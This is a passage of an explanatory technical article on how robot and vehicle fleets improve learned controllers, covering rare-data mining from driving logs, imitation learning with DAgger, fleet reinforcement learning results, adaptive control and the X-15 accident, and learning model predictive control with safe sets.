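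They also tried choosing the tracks that the detector got most wrong, by comparing its output with the correct answers. This mostly selected hard objects, which didn't help the detector improve. Engineers would therefore need to sort even a perfect record of a model's mistakes before training on it.

People don't have to label the ordinary tracks. Jiang and colleagues used a larger model, too slow to run in a car, to label them automatically. A detector trained this way did as well on common vehicles as one trained entirely on human labels, but on large vehicles its average precision (a combined measure of missed and false detections, out of 100) was 43.6, compared with 60.2 for the detector trained on human labels. It rose to 57.1 when people labelled the rarest 3% of the remaining tracks, and labelling 6% eliminated the difference. Automatic labelling saves a lot of work, but it is least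 reliable for the objects that engineers most need to add.

### Searching a fleet's recordings

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *WOD-E2E* how little of a fleet's driving may be worth keeping. They searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's logs for situations such as people directing traffic, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. They mostly applied written rules to automatic labels, and also used Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to look for other unusual objects. The search returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the logged miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the results, leaving 0.03% of the original driving.

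The 30% measures how often a search result was worth keeping, but not how many useful scenes the search missed. The rules, like any list made in advance, also cover only situations that someone thought to describe.

Searching in ordinary language makes it easier to add to the list. In *RefAV*, by Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), a user might ask for a vehicle turning left across the car's path in the rain. A language model translates the request into a short program built from 28 basic functions, such as "turning" and "accelerating", and the program runs on the recorded tracks. The original version couldn't have searched for the rain, because it had no functions for weather or lighting. Davidson and colleagues also considered it too slow for real fleets.

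Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, added functions that query a vision-language model about weather, traffic lights or objects attached to a vehicle. Their system also runs each program on real logs and gives the language model a summary of the results so that it can correct typical errors, such as swapping the two objects in a relation or setting a threshold so strict that nothing matches.

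The system had the best balanced accuracy in the 2026 challenge, at 77%, where guessing would score 50%. A search could also score 77% by finding 55% of the matching moments and correctly leaving out 99% of the rest, because balanced accuracy is the average of those two rates. If the situation made up 0.03% of driving, only about one in 60 of that search's results would be right. It would still save reviewers a great deal of time, but they would have to check the results and would never see 45% of the matching moments.

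Language models can also look for unusual scenes without being told what kind to find. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses one to list the elements in written descriptions of driving scenes and ranks the scenes by how few others contain the same elements. People then check the results. A hazard that the description leaves out can't affect the ranking.

Rarity alone doesn't make a clip useful, so Dimlioglu and colleagues instead estimate how much each kind of data would improve the driving software. They divide the clips into groups, for example by city, and run small training experiments to fit a curve for each group i:

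predicted gain from n clips = a_i × (1 − e^(−n/τ_i))

Here a_i is the most that the group can add to the driving score, and a larger τ_i means that the gain from each additional clip shrinks more slowly. The method takes each clip from the group with the largest expected gain. Suppose group A can add up to 10 points with τ = 1,000, and group B can add up to 4 points with τ = 100. The first clip from B adds about 0.04 points, four times as much as the first clip from A. The method would take about 140 clips from B before taking any from A.

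In tests with a planner that had won a driving challenge, this method needed up to about 80% less data than other selection rules, including those based on uncertainty and diversity. It matched the performance of training on the full dataset with 42% fewer clips. However, learning to handle a situation that never appears in the validation data adds nothing to the predicted gain, so the method does not prioritize collecting more examples of it.

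### Confident mistakes

The main weakness of selection by uncertainty is that it misses confident mistakes. If the drone's detector reports clear sky with near certainty when a draped crane is in view, this method won't flag the image.

SCOD is vulnerable to this when the network is a classifier. For a yes/no detector that assigns probability p to its answer, F contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Other things equal, the confident answer gets a score about 250 times lower, whether it is right or wrong. The satellite network estimates a pose instead of choosing a class, so its score doesn't shrink in this way. Its score can still be low, though, when an image resembles the training data but the network's pose estimate is wrong.

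*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Thirumani Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) measured the problem in VGGT, a widely used model that reconstructs scenes and camera positions from images. VGGT outputs confidence scores for the points of the scene but not for the camera positions. It got the camera positions badly wrong on 35% of 903 deliberately difficult image pairs. Low confidence was a useful warning overall, but among pairs with similar confidence it identified the failures little better than chance.

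The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict failures from the model's internal activations. The probe caught many of the confident mistakes, including an aerial and a ground view of the same gate. If engineers labelled the half of the pairs with the lowest confidence, they would miss about 18% of the failures, compared with about 5% if they used the probe to choose the half. Probing also worked on a second model, so a network may contain evidence of an error that its output doesn't show. However, the probe must be trained on known failures, and it missed some failures, such as a pair with an extreme difference in zoom.

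Filters based on behaviour can miss confident mistakes too. *nuReasoning* (2026) has Gemini score driving clips from 1 to 10, and counts a clip as valuable only if something unusual clearly changes how the car drives. This works when a human driver reacts to the hazard. But a self-driving car that doesn't notice a hazard may not brake or swerve, so the clip could get a low score unless the car nearly hits something.

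Later images can expose some of these errors. Cao and colleagues track objects backwards through a recording, because objects are sometimes easier to follow from later frames. Engineers could compare these tracks with what the detector reported at the time and label where the two differ. This would reveal a tree that the drone missed at 30 metres and recognised at 10, but not a crane that both the detector and the offline model misidentified.

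Labelling a random sample doesn't depend on a model to choose the images, but it finds rare mistakes slowly. If one image in 10,000 contains a confident mistake, engineers must label about 30,000 random images for a 95% chance of finding one. For a mistake that occurs once in a billion images, they would need to label about 3 billion.

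## Retraining a shared controller on the experience of a fleet

Labelled recordings improve a fleet only after engineers retrain the controller on them and copy the new version to every machine. The simplest way to retrain is imitation, in which the controller learns to do what an expert did in each recorded situation. This works poorly if the expert was in control throughout the recordings, because the controller's own small mistakes lead it into situations the expert never encountered.

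### Why a copied policy drifts

Suppose a pilot flies the delivery drone down the middle of a street a hundred times, and a policy learns to copy the pilot's commands. The pilot never strays towards the buildings, so the recordings hardly show how to get back from there. One slightly wrong command puts the drone a metre to the side, where the view is less familiar, so the next command is more likely to be wrong too.

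Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations the expert visits. Then

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

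One factor of T arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. On a flight of 1,000 steps with an ε of 1 in 10,000, the drone would lose an average of 0.1 steps if each mistake spoiled a single step. If the first mistake spoiled the rest of the flight, it would lose about 48 steps on average, and nearly four times as many on a flight twice as long.

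This is a worst case. Some tasks do reach it, but a drone in a wide street may well find its own way back.

### Collecting corrections where the learner goes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task. For each situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
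3. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. A policy trained only on a person's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its recordings contained no examples of getting free.

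Under DAgger's assumptions, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T:

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations that the successive policies visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If a pilot can always bring the drone back to its path within three steps, u is about 3. If the wrong action flies the drone into a crane, no pilot can undo it, so u can be as large as T and the bound again grows as T². DAgger therefore protects much better against drift than against mistakes that nobody can recover from.

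The proof also assumes that the expert can name the right action wherever the learner ends up, and that the number of rounds grows roughly with uT. The training error must be strongly convex, which means roughly that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards around it. The kart's simple linear controller met this condition, but a large neural network does not. The theorem therefore explains well why corrections help modern robots, but it does not guarantee that they will.

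DAgger also has an unfinished policy control the machine. In human-gated DAgger, a variant for real robots, a person watches and takes over when something starts to go wrong, and the policy learns from the takeovers.

### Learning from outcomes as well as corrections

Takeovers can fix large mistakes, but they interrupt the task, vary in quality and do little to make a robot faster. For these reasons, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) adds reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to how its attempts turn out. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

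A person labels each attempt a success or a failure. The system then charges one point for every step, plus a large penalty for failing. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the points still to come. In a successful attempt, that is minus the number of steps remaining. The system scores a stretch of actions by its advantage:

advantage = points during the stretch + value afterwards − value before

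Suppose the value rises from −100 to −60 over 30 steps. The advantage is −30 − 60 + 100 = 10, because the robot did 40 steps' worth of work in 30. If it instead drops the shirt it is folding and the value falls to −150, the advantage is −80.

The system marks stretches above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative, and always marks human corrections as positive. It trains the policy on all of them, with the mark as an extra input. During use, the robot always receives the positive mark, so it favours the kind of action that led to progress. This lets the policy learn from failed attempts, which plain imitation would have to discard or copy.

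The robots collect a batch of data, the engineers retrain the policy from the original pretrained model, and the robots then collect another batch. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, training on the robots' own experience roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour.

In one test, the engineers targeted a single fault by laying out a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Running 1,200 attempts is practical when a fault is easy to reproduce on a table, but a drone fleet can't collect that many encounters with a draped crane.

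### Learning While Deploying

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) shorten the wait between batches by retraining while the robots work. Sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy for eight tasks. Four robots handled four kinds of grocery restocking. The other 12, three to a task, brewed tea, made juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes. These longer tasks typically take three to five minutes.

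Training had three stages:

1. The policy imitated 337 hours of human demonstrations.
2. It went through reinforcement learning on 652 hours of stored recordings. These included the demonstrations, successes and failures of earlier policies, and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail.
3. The robots ran the policy for four hours, collecting about 60 robot-hours of new data, and people took over where necessary. A central computer kept training on a roughly equal mix of old and new data, which may also limit forgetting, and sent out an updated policy every 50 training steps.

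In a separate eight-hour run, half of the finished attempts were available for training within 41 seconds, and half of the policy updates reached a robot within 38 seconds.

The central component is a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates how likely the attempt is to succeed if the robot carries out one second of movements, a, in situation s. The only reward comes at the end of a successful attempt, so the critic is trained to predict, for each second, the value of the situation that follows. This carries information about the final reward back to earlier seconds.

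To value that next situation, Wang and colleagues model the whole distribution of values and use a high quantile of it, because a good continuation may exist even when the average is low. Suppose the recordings contain ten ways of continuing, and the critic gives eight of them a value of 0.2 and two a value of 0.9. The average is 0.34, while the 0.9 quantile is 0.9. When the distribution is very spread out, the system uses a lower quantile to avoid relying on overestimates. The final score on the long tasks was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a version that learned a single number.

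The policy then moves towards actions that the critic rates highly:

new probability of a ∝ probability under the imitation policy × exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

With the researchers' setting of λ = 2, the probability of movements rated 0.9 rises by a factor of about 1.4 relative to movements rated 0.2. This effect is small, but it applies to each of the 180 to 300 choices in a long task. Under the formula, movements the imitation policy would never produce keep a probability of zero, so the method refines what the robot can already roughly do.

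| Policy | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Method of Amin and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, with fleet data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Of the 19-point gain from the first row to the last, 12 points came from the stored recordings and 7 from the fleet's four hours of work. The fleet's work still removed more than half of the remaining shortfall, mostly on the long tasks. The comparison with the two rival methods is less clear because Learning While Deploying also used 316 hours of stored attempts and exploration that the rivals did not use.

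The final average of 95% also combines two measures, so it is not quite a success rate. On the grocery tasks, it counts completed attempts. On the long tasks, evaluators gave each sub-step 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a flawed or repeated one, and 0 for a failure, then averaged the points. A score of 0.91 for serving tea therefore does not mean that the robot serves it in 91% of attempts. If a task had seven sub-steps and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, the robot would complete the whole task in about 52% of attempts. The true figure may be much higher, because real sub-steps are not independent and half points can go to steps the robot did finish.

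### Collective Experience Learning

The 16 robots still needed people ready to take over. Providing enough people is harder with a hundred robots, so *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) does without human corrections once a policy performs reasonably well. Its system, Collective Experience Learning, trains the policy to imitate the fleet's successful attempts and uses the failed attempts to determine which parts of the successful ones to train on most.

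They trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. The longest was packing a phone, manual, cable, charger and case into a box, which takes two to three minutes. Retraining works as follows:

1. A person labels each attempt. Successful attempts go into a shared store. The robots never imitate a failed attempt, but the system uses it as a search query.
2. The query is a clip of up to three seconds that ends a third of a second before the failed attempt does. The system describes each frame by its visual features and the positions of the robot's joints.
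3. The system searches every stored success for the stretch that most resembles the clip. The stretch can be up to twice as long as the clip, in case the successful robot moved more slowly. The system keeps the ten closest stretches and adds a second of recording on either side.
4. It updates the priority of every one-second sequence of actions in the store: new priority = 0.88 × old priority + the share of the sequence that lies inside a retrieved stretch.
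5. The policy trains on the stored sequences, drawing each one in proportion to its priority, and the updated version goes back to the fleet.

A new sequence starts with a priority of 0.5. If the next failure retrieves it, its priority rises to 1.44. Otherwise, its priority falls to 0.44. The policy then practises a retrieved sequence about three times as often as one that was left out. The priority of a sequence that every failure retrieves approaches 8.3.

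In one example, a robot failed to grip the corner of a T-shirt it was about to fold in half. The search found the same moment in successful attempts with shirts of other colours.

In tests on phone packaging with 16 robots, the search appeared essential. The full method raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%, while training on all stored successes equally lowered it to 64.2%. Leaving out the extra second on either side of each stretch reduced it to 57.5%.

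For the main results, Yu and colleagues ran 120 trials per task on two robots that had collected no training data. The last column gives the success rate of six people operating the robots remotely.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
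| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Before they were retrained on the fleet's experience, the policies had already learned from demonstrations and human corrections. On phone packaging, policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded 1.7% of the time, and corrections raised that to 79.2%. Most of the skill therefore came from people, and training on the fleet's own experience made it reliable.

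That last part is harder than it looks, because errors accumulate over a long task. Phone packaging has ten steps. If they were equally difficult and independent, a 79.2% success rate for the whole task would mean a 2.3% failure rate per step, and a 98.3% success rate would mean 0.17%, about one-fourteenth as high.

Yu and colleagues also beat the method of Amin and colleagues by 11.5 percentage points on average, but they ran that method for only one round. On phone packaging, it had 458 new attempts to learn from, whereas the 96 robots made 9,834. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the complete system, including its size, but weak evidence that its learning rule is better.

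### What more robots add

On phone packaging, success rose steadily with the size of the training fleet:

| Robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, the policy's success rate fell below its initial 79.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets collect too few successes to match the variety of their failures. Failures fell from six in 120 trials with 64 robots to two in 120 with 96. That difference could be chance, but the overall trend is too strong to be chance.

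Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots gathered about six times as much data as 16. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of having many different robots from that of more data. A small fleet running for longer might have done as well, or it might have learned the quirks of its few workstations.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *SOP*, the training system on which Learning While Deploying builds, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared one, two and four robots with a three-hour limit. More robots gave better final performance, which they attribute to less overfitting to a single station. Learning also sped up roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

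Human corrections benefited less from larger fleets. On stool assembly, human-gated DAgger reached 80.0% with eight robots but only 63.3% with 16, possibly because the operators had too many robots to watch.

Robots in a large fleet also break down often. During the 96-robot run, a fault stopped at least one robot every 22 minutes on average. The others kept working, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults. Yu and colleagues estimate that if every robot had waited for the slowest one before each update, the fleet would have collected a third as many attempts.

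### The work that people still do

The 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute. After each one, somebody had to judge it a success or failure and put the phone, box and accessories back in place. People also monitored the robots' safety. Collective Experience Learning removes the need for skilled operators during this stage, but the remaining human work grows with the fleet.

How much resetting and labeling people would have to do outside a laboratory depends on the job. On a packing line, the next box arrives without a reset, and a later inspection could supply the label. In a home, people are unlikely to want to unfold a T-shirt so that the robot can try again. A delivery drone needs no reset, and it is easy to check whether the parcel reached the doorstep and label the delivery accordingly.

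That label can be misleading, though. If a drone passes 10 centimetres from a crane and still delivers its parcel, the flight counts as a success, so a system that imitates successes would copy the near miss. Engineers would need a stricter definition of success that includes, for example, a minimum distance from obstacles.

### How much of this was unforeseen

Testing on robots that had collected no training data is a useful check, because two robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear. But the test robots did the same tasks with the same kinds of object, and the shirts came in the same three colours as in training. Wang and colleagues varied more, including the products, clutter, shelf layouts and wording of instructions. Researchers still chose the tasks and the kinds of variation in advance. Both experiments are strong evidence that a fleet can make a known task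 more reliable, but they provide little evidence about situations that nobody had planned for.

The way these methods work suggests that all three would struggle with truly new situations, where the first good response has to come from existing skill, luck or a person. Collective Experience Learning needs a stored success that resembles the failure. If every robot fails in some new situation, the ten closest stored successful stretches will come from a different situation, and the policy will practise the wrong thing. Learning While Deploying can only strengthen movements that its imitation policy might produce. Amin and colleagues say that their method relies on chance variation in the policy and on human interventions to discover new solutions.

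A fleet can still help by finding the new situation sooner and passing the solution on. If a situation arises once in 10,000 attempts, a robot that makes about 100 attempts a day has a 1% chance of meeting it that day, while the 96-robot fleet has a 63% chance. But even if the fleet meets it, it will probably have only one or two examples by the end of the day.

Failures were also acceptable for these robots, but they would not be for a drone fleet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety during operation. Drones could instead learn from flights that a runtime monitor cut short, with each emergency landing counted as a failure, but this would leave out any danger that the monitor missed.

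### What 118 successes in 120 trials can establish

The improvement on phone packaging, from 95 successes in 120 trials to 118, is far too large to be due to chance. The final failure rate is much less certain. With two failures in 120 trials, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5.9%. This interval assumes that the trials were independent and typical of future use. With only two test robots, the trials also provide little evidence of how much reliability varies between robots.

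Such a test can also miss rare situations, as the drone's training images missed the draped crane. A situation that comes up once in 1,000 attempts has an 89% chance of not appearing in 120 trials.

Engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. At its measured rate, the phone-packing policy would fail about 500 times in 30,000 trials.

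A fleet makes a test of this size practical, because 96 robots working at the same pace could complete 30,000 attempts in about three days. The engineers would have to keep the policy fixed throughout, since the result applies only to the version they tested. The result would also apply only to the conditions of those three days.

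## Controllers that keep learning while they run

A policy frozen for a long test cannot adapt when one of a drone's motors weakens mid-flight. Periodic retraining helps only once engineers release a new, tested version. Other controllers change themselves while they run, and each change takes effect before anyone has tested it. Learning While Deploying falls between periodic retraining and these self-changing controllers, because a central computer retrained the policy but sent each new version to robots that were still working.

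Control engineers have studied self-changing controllers for about seven decades, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). This field, called adaptive control, aims to control systems with unknown properties in real time. Its history includes stability proofs and a fatal accident.

### A gain that adjusts itself

Let x be the drone's tilt away from level, in degrees. A badly packed parcel has made the drone unstable, so any tilt grows unless the motors counteract it:

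ẋ = ax + u

Here ẋ is the rate at which the tilt changes, u is the correction from the motors, and a is how fast a tilt grows by itself. The controller pushes back in proportion to the tilt:

u = −kx

The number k is the gain. Together the two equations give ẋ = (a − k)x, so the tilt shrinks only if k is larger than a. A designer who doesn't know a could choose a very large fixed gain. An adaptive controller instead starts low and raises the gain for as long as there is any tilt:

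k̇ = γx²

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose that a and γ are both 1, and that the drone starts with a tilt of 1 degree and a gain of zero. Dividing the equation for ẋ by the one for k̇ removes time and leaves a relation between tilt and gain:

x² = 1 + 2k − k²

The tilt x peaks at √2, or about 1.41 degrees, after 0.6 seconds, when the gain k reaches 1. After 3 seconds, the tilt is down to a tenth of a degree. It reaches zero when k is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the gain stops changing there.

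The drone is now stable, but it tilted further first. If a were 10, the tilt would peak at about 10 degrees, which might be too much near a wall. Raising γ to 100 in the original example limits the peak to 1.005 degrees, but then the gain ends up at about 11. Little can be inferred about a from the final gain, because the gain only has to be large enough to stabilize the drone, and the controller receives no further information once the tilt is gone.

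Real aircraft show the same early excursion. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a test flight in NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, in which engineers used the flaps of a remotely piloted aircraft to try to make it unstable in roll, but only made it neutrally stable. Under the learning controller, the aircraft rolled back and forth a few times and then navigated normally. A human pilot could also fly it, but with large oscillations on the first attempt.

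### The proof, and what it leaves out

Engineers prove that such a controller is stable with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that can never increase as the system runs. For the drone, a suitable one is

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

where k* is any fixed number larger than a. Only the proof uses k*, so the controller doesn't need it. Differentiating V and substituting the equations for ẋ and k̇ gives

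V̇ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

The unknown gain has cancelled out. V can never rise, so neither the tilt nor the gain can grow without limit. V also can't fall below zero, so the total of x² over time is finite, and the tilt must shrink to zero.

This holds for every value of a, so the designer needs no list of parcels. But the proof assumes that the equations include everything that acts on the drone, so it doesn't cover unforeseen situations in which something else acts on it.

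Now add a steady wind that pushes the drone with constant strength d:

ẋ = ax + u + d

Once the gain exceeds a, the tilt settles near d/(k − a), where the correction balances the wind. It never reaches zero, so the gain never stops rising:

k̇ ≈ γd²/(k − a)², which gives k ≈ a + (3γd²t)^(1/3)

If a, γ and d are all 1, the gain is about 15.5 after 1,000 seconds and 145 after a million. In the proof, the wind adds xd to V̇. When x is small, xd can outweigh the negative term, and V can rise.

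As the gain drifts upward, the drone seems to fly better, because a higher gain leaves a smaller tilt. In these equations the rising gain would be harmless. In a real drone, however, the electronics and motors take time to respond to commands, and a correction that is both strong and late pushes the drone past level. If two such stages each have a lag of 0.1 seconds, a standard stability test shows that the drone starts to oscillate when the gain exceeds about 16.2, which it does after roughly 20 minutes of steady wind. The oscillation makes x² larger, so the gain rises even faster, and this rule cannot lower it.

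In 1985, Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with stability proofs could become unstable on a seemingly simple system with fast dynamics missing from the designer's model. A small, persistent disturbance could be enough to cause the instability.

One remedy, called projection, is to keep the gain within fixed limits. A cap of 10 would stop the example's drift well short of 16.2 and leave a tilt of about 0.11 degrees. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps simple adaptive systems bounded for a certain class of missing dynamics, and demonstrates it on Rohrs's own counterexample. Another remedy lets the gain leak away slowly:

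k̇ = γx² − σk

With σ = 0.01, the gain settles at about 5.3 in the steady wind. In calm air, however, it shrinks until some tilt returns, and the drone ends up 0.1 degrees off level.

The cap gives up much of what made the original proof attractive, because the designer has to know in advance that a gain of 10 is enough for any parcel the drone might carry and safe with any lag in its motors. The controller can still adapt to values nobody predicted, but only within the range the designer planned for.

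### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, explain that the controller measured oscillation at the frequencies where instability was likely to appear. If there was too much, it lowered the gains, and otherwise it raised them. This kept the gains as high as stability allowed in both thin and thick air. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher, especially during re-entry.

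On 15 November 1967, about a minute after launch, an electric motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight and went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported a spin. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees per second, as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up after another 17 seconds, and Adams was killed.

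Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the first and only loss of a crew in an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the electrical fault, so the adaptive system did not start it, and they point out that nobody had tested the experiment for high altitude. They also fault a cockpit instrument that showed different things in different modes, and the ground controllers, who kept telling Adams that he looked good after signs of trouble had appeared.

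But Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from the adaptive system's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control. NASA (2015) adds that the oscillation prevented recovery from the dive. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but had considered this harmless.

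The X-15 case differs from the drone example in that it involved no slow drift, and the MH-96 could lower its gains as well as raise them. The more general weakness in both cases is that adaptation takes the gain close to the point where the hardware's physical limits matter. For the drone these limits are the lags in its motors, and for the X-15 they include how far and how fast its control surfaces could move.

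Dydek and colleagues replaced the MH-96 in a simulation with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof and accounts for the limited travel of the control surfaces. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one surface. The original controller lost control much as in the real accident, while the new one recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They infer that a modern design would have flown all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights safely. This goes further than the evidence, because they knew which accident to prepare for. The simulation also left out the pilot and the confusing instrument that the pilot misread, and they had no flight-recorder data from the crash.

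NASA took a more cautious approach with the Space Launch System, a rocket for carrying astronauts beyond Earth orbit. Engineers designed a conventional controller with fixed gains and added a simple adaptive part that raises the overall gain if the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it if undesirable oscillations appear. In 2013 they tested the software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's motion. NASA says fixed gains would be enough if there were no uncertainty about the vehicle or its environment. It also reports that better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of a set of past launch-vehicle failures that began with some other malfunction.

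### Learning from successful runs

An adaptive gain adjusts to errors within seconds. A controller can also learn from one run of a task to the next, which allows firm limits on its behavior while it learns.

Model predictive control is a common way to choose actions. At every step the controller uses a model of the machine to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and plans again. Its weakness is that the plan doesn't account for what happens after its last step. A car that plans four steps ahead may find a fast, legal route for those four steps and then be unable to stop before a wall at step six.

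In learning model predictive control, by Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, every plan must end somewhere the machine has already been. The controller stores the states, such as positions and speeds, from every earlier run that reached the goal. This collection is the safe set, SS. For each stored state x, it also records Q(x), the lowest cost that any earlier run paid to get from x to the goal. At step t of a new run, it plans N steps by minimising

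h(x_t, u_t) + … + h(x_{t+N−1}, u_{t+N−1}) + Q(x_{t+N})

where h is the cost of one step. The plan must obey the model and all the constraints, and x_{t+N} must be in SS.

The controller always has an acceptable plan. At the start of a run, it can use the first N steps of an old run. Suppose the drone plans four steps ahead, and its plan ends where it was at step 20 of yesterday's flight. After taking one step, it can keep the other three and add the command it gave at step 20 yesterday, which leads to yesterday's step 21. The new plan also has four steps and ends in the safe set. The drone can repeat this at every step, so the constraints hold for the whole run.

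A similar argument shows that the cost can't rise from one run to the next:

cost of the last run ≥ planned cost at the start of this run ≥ actual cost of this run

The first inequality holds because repeating the last run is one of the available plans. The second holds because, after each step, the extended plan's cost equals the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step just taken, and replanning cannot raise the cost above that.

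In one of Rosolia and Borrelli's simulations, a simplified car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target. The first run took 39 steps, and the next five took 21, 18, 17, 16 and 16. In another simulation, the quantity being minimized fell from 57.2 to 49.93 after a single run and settled at 49.92, the best possible value. When the car had an unknown acceleration limit, which the controller estimated as it learned, the car again got down to 16 steps.

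A cost that never rises may still stop falling before it reaches the true optimum. When the problem has several separate good solutions, the general proof guarantees at most a local optimum, so a car whose first run passed an obstacle on the left may keep improving that route and never try the right. *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties of the Iterative Learning Model Predictive Controller* (Rosolia, Lian and colleagues, 2020) shows that for linear systems without disturbances, the cost keeps falling until it reaches the true optimum, provided that a condition engineers can check is met.

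### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee requires that the model predict the next state exactly, that nothing disturb the machine, and that every run have the same starting point, constraints and objective. It also requires a first successful run to learn from, which is often easy to get. A racing car, for example, can begin with a very slow lap.

A draped crane that appears overnight breaks the assumption that the constraints haven't changed. The safe set still includes positions from yesterday's flight that the crane now occupies. If the drone's detector misses the crane, the controller will plan a path into it and treat the end of that path as safe. If the detector finds the crane, the drone can add a constraint, but the proof no longer applies because it assumes the drone can continue yesterday's flight, which passes through the crane.

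A weakened motor breaks the assumption of an exact model, because repeating yesterday's command at step 20 no longer leads to yesterday's state at step 21. Even ordinary wind is a disturbance, and Rosolia and Borrelli state that the original method loses all its guarantees when there are disturbances. A racing car used a simplified version in real time, but for nonlinear systems like cars, that simplification generally gives up the guarantees too.

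### Enlarging a region already proved safe

One successful flight in wind shows only that the drone survived the gusts it met. A different gust may carry it somewhere new tomorrow, even in the same place and with the same command. In *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019) therefore include in the controller's safe set every state that an allowed disturbance could have produced, along with a policy that would bring the machine back from it. The method requires disturbances to stay within a known limit.

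The drone that must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its corridor shows how the region grows. At each step, it can correct its position by up to 0.5 metres, and the wind can push it by up to 0.4 metres. Once it is within 0.4 metres of the centre, it can always stay there, so this is the small region it starts with. From up to 0.5 metres out, it can return to that region in one step, whatever the wind does. Each extra step of planning adds 0.1 metres to that distance, so with a four-step plan the first run can safely start up to 0.8 metres from the centre. The next three runs can start up to 1.2, 1.6 and 2 metres away.

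This is a form of safe exploration, in which a machine tries new states only if it has a guaranteed way back to old ones. It makes a cautious controller less cautious without risking the machine while it learns. However, the expansion depends on the designers' figures for the motors and the wind, and includes no check of them. If the wind could really push the drone by 0.6 metres, even the starting region would be unsafe.

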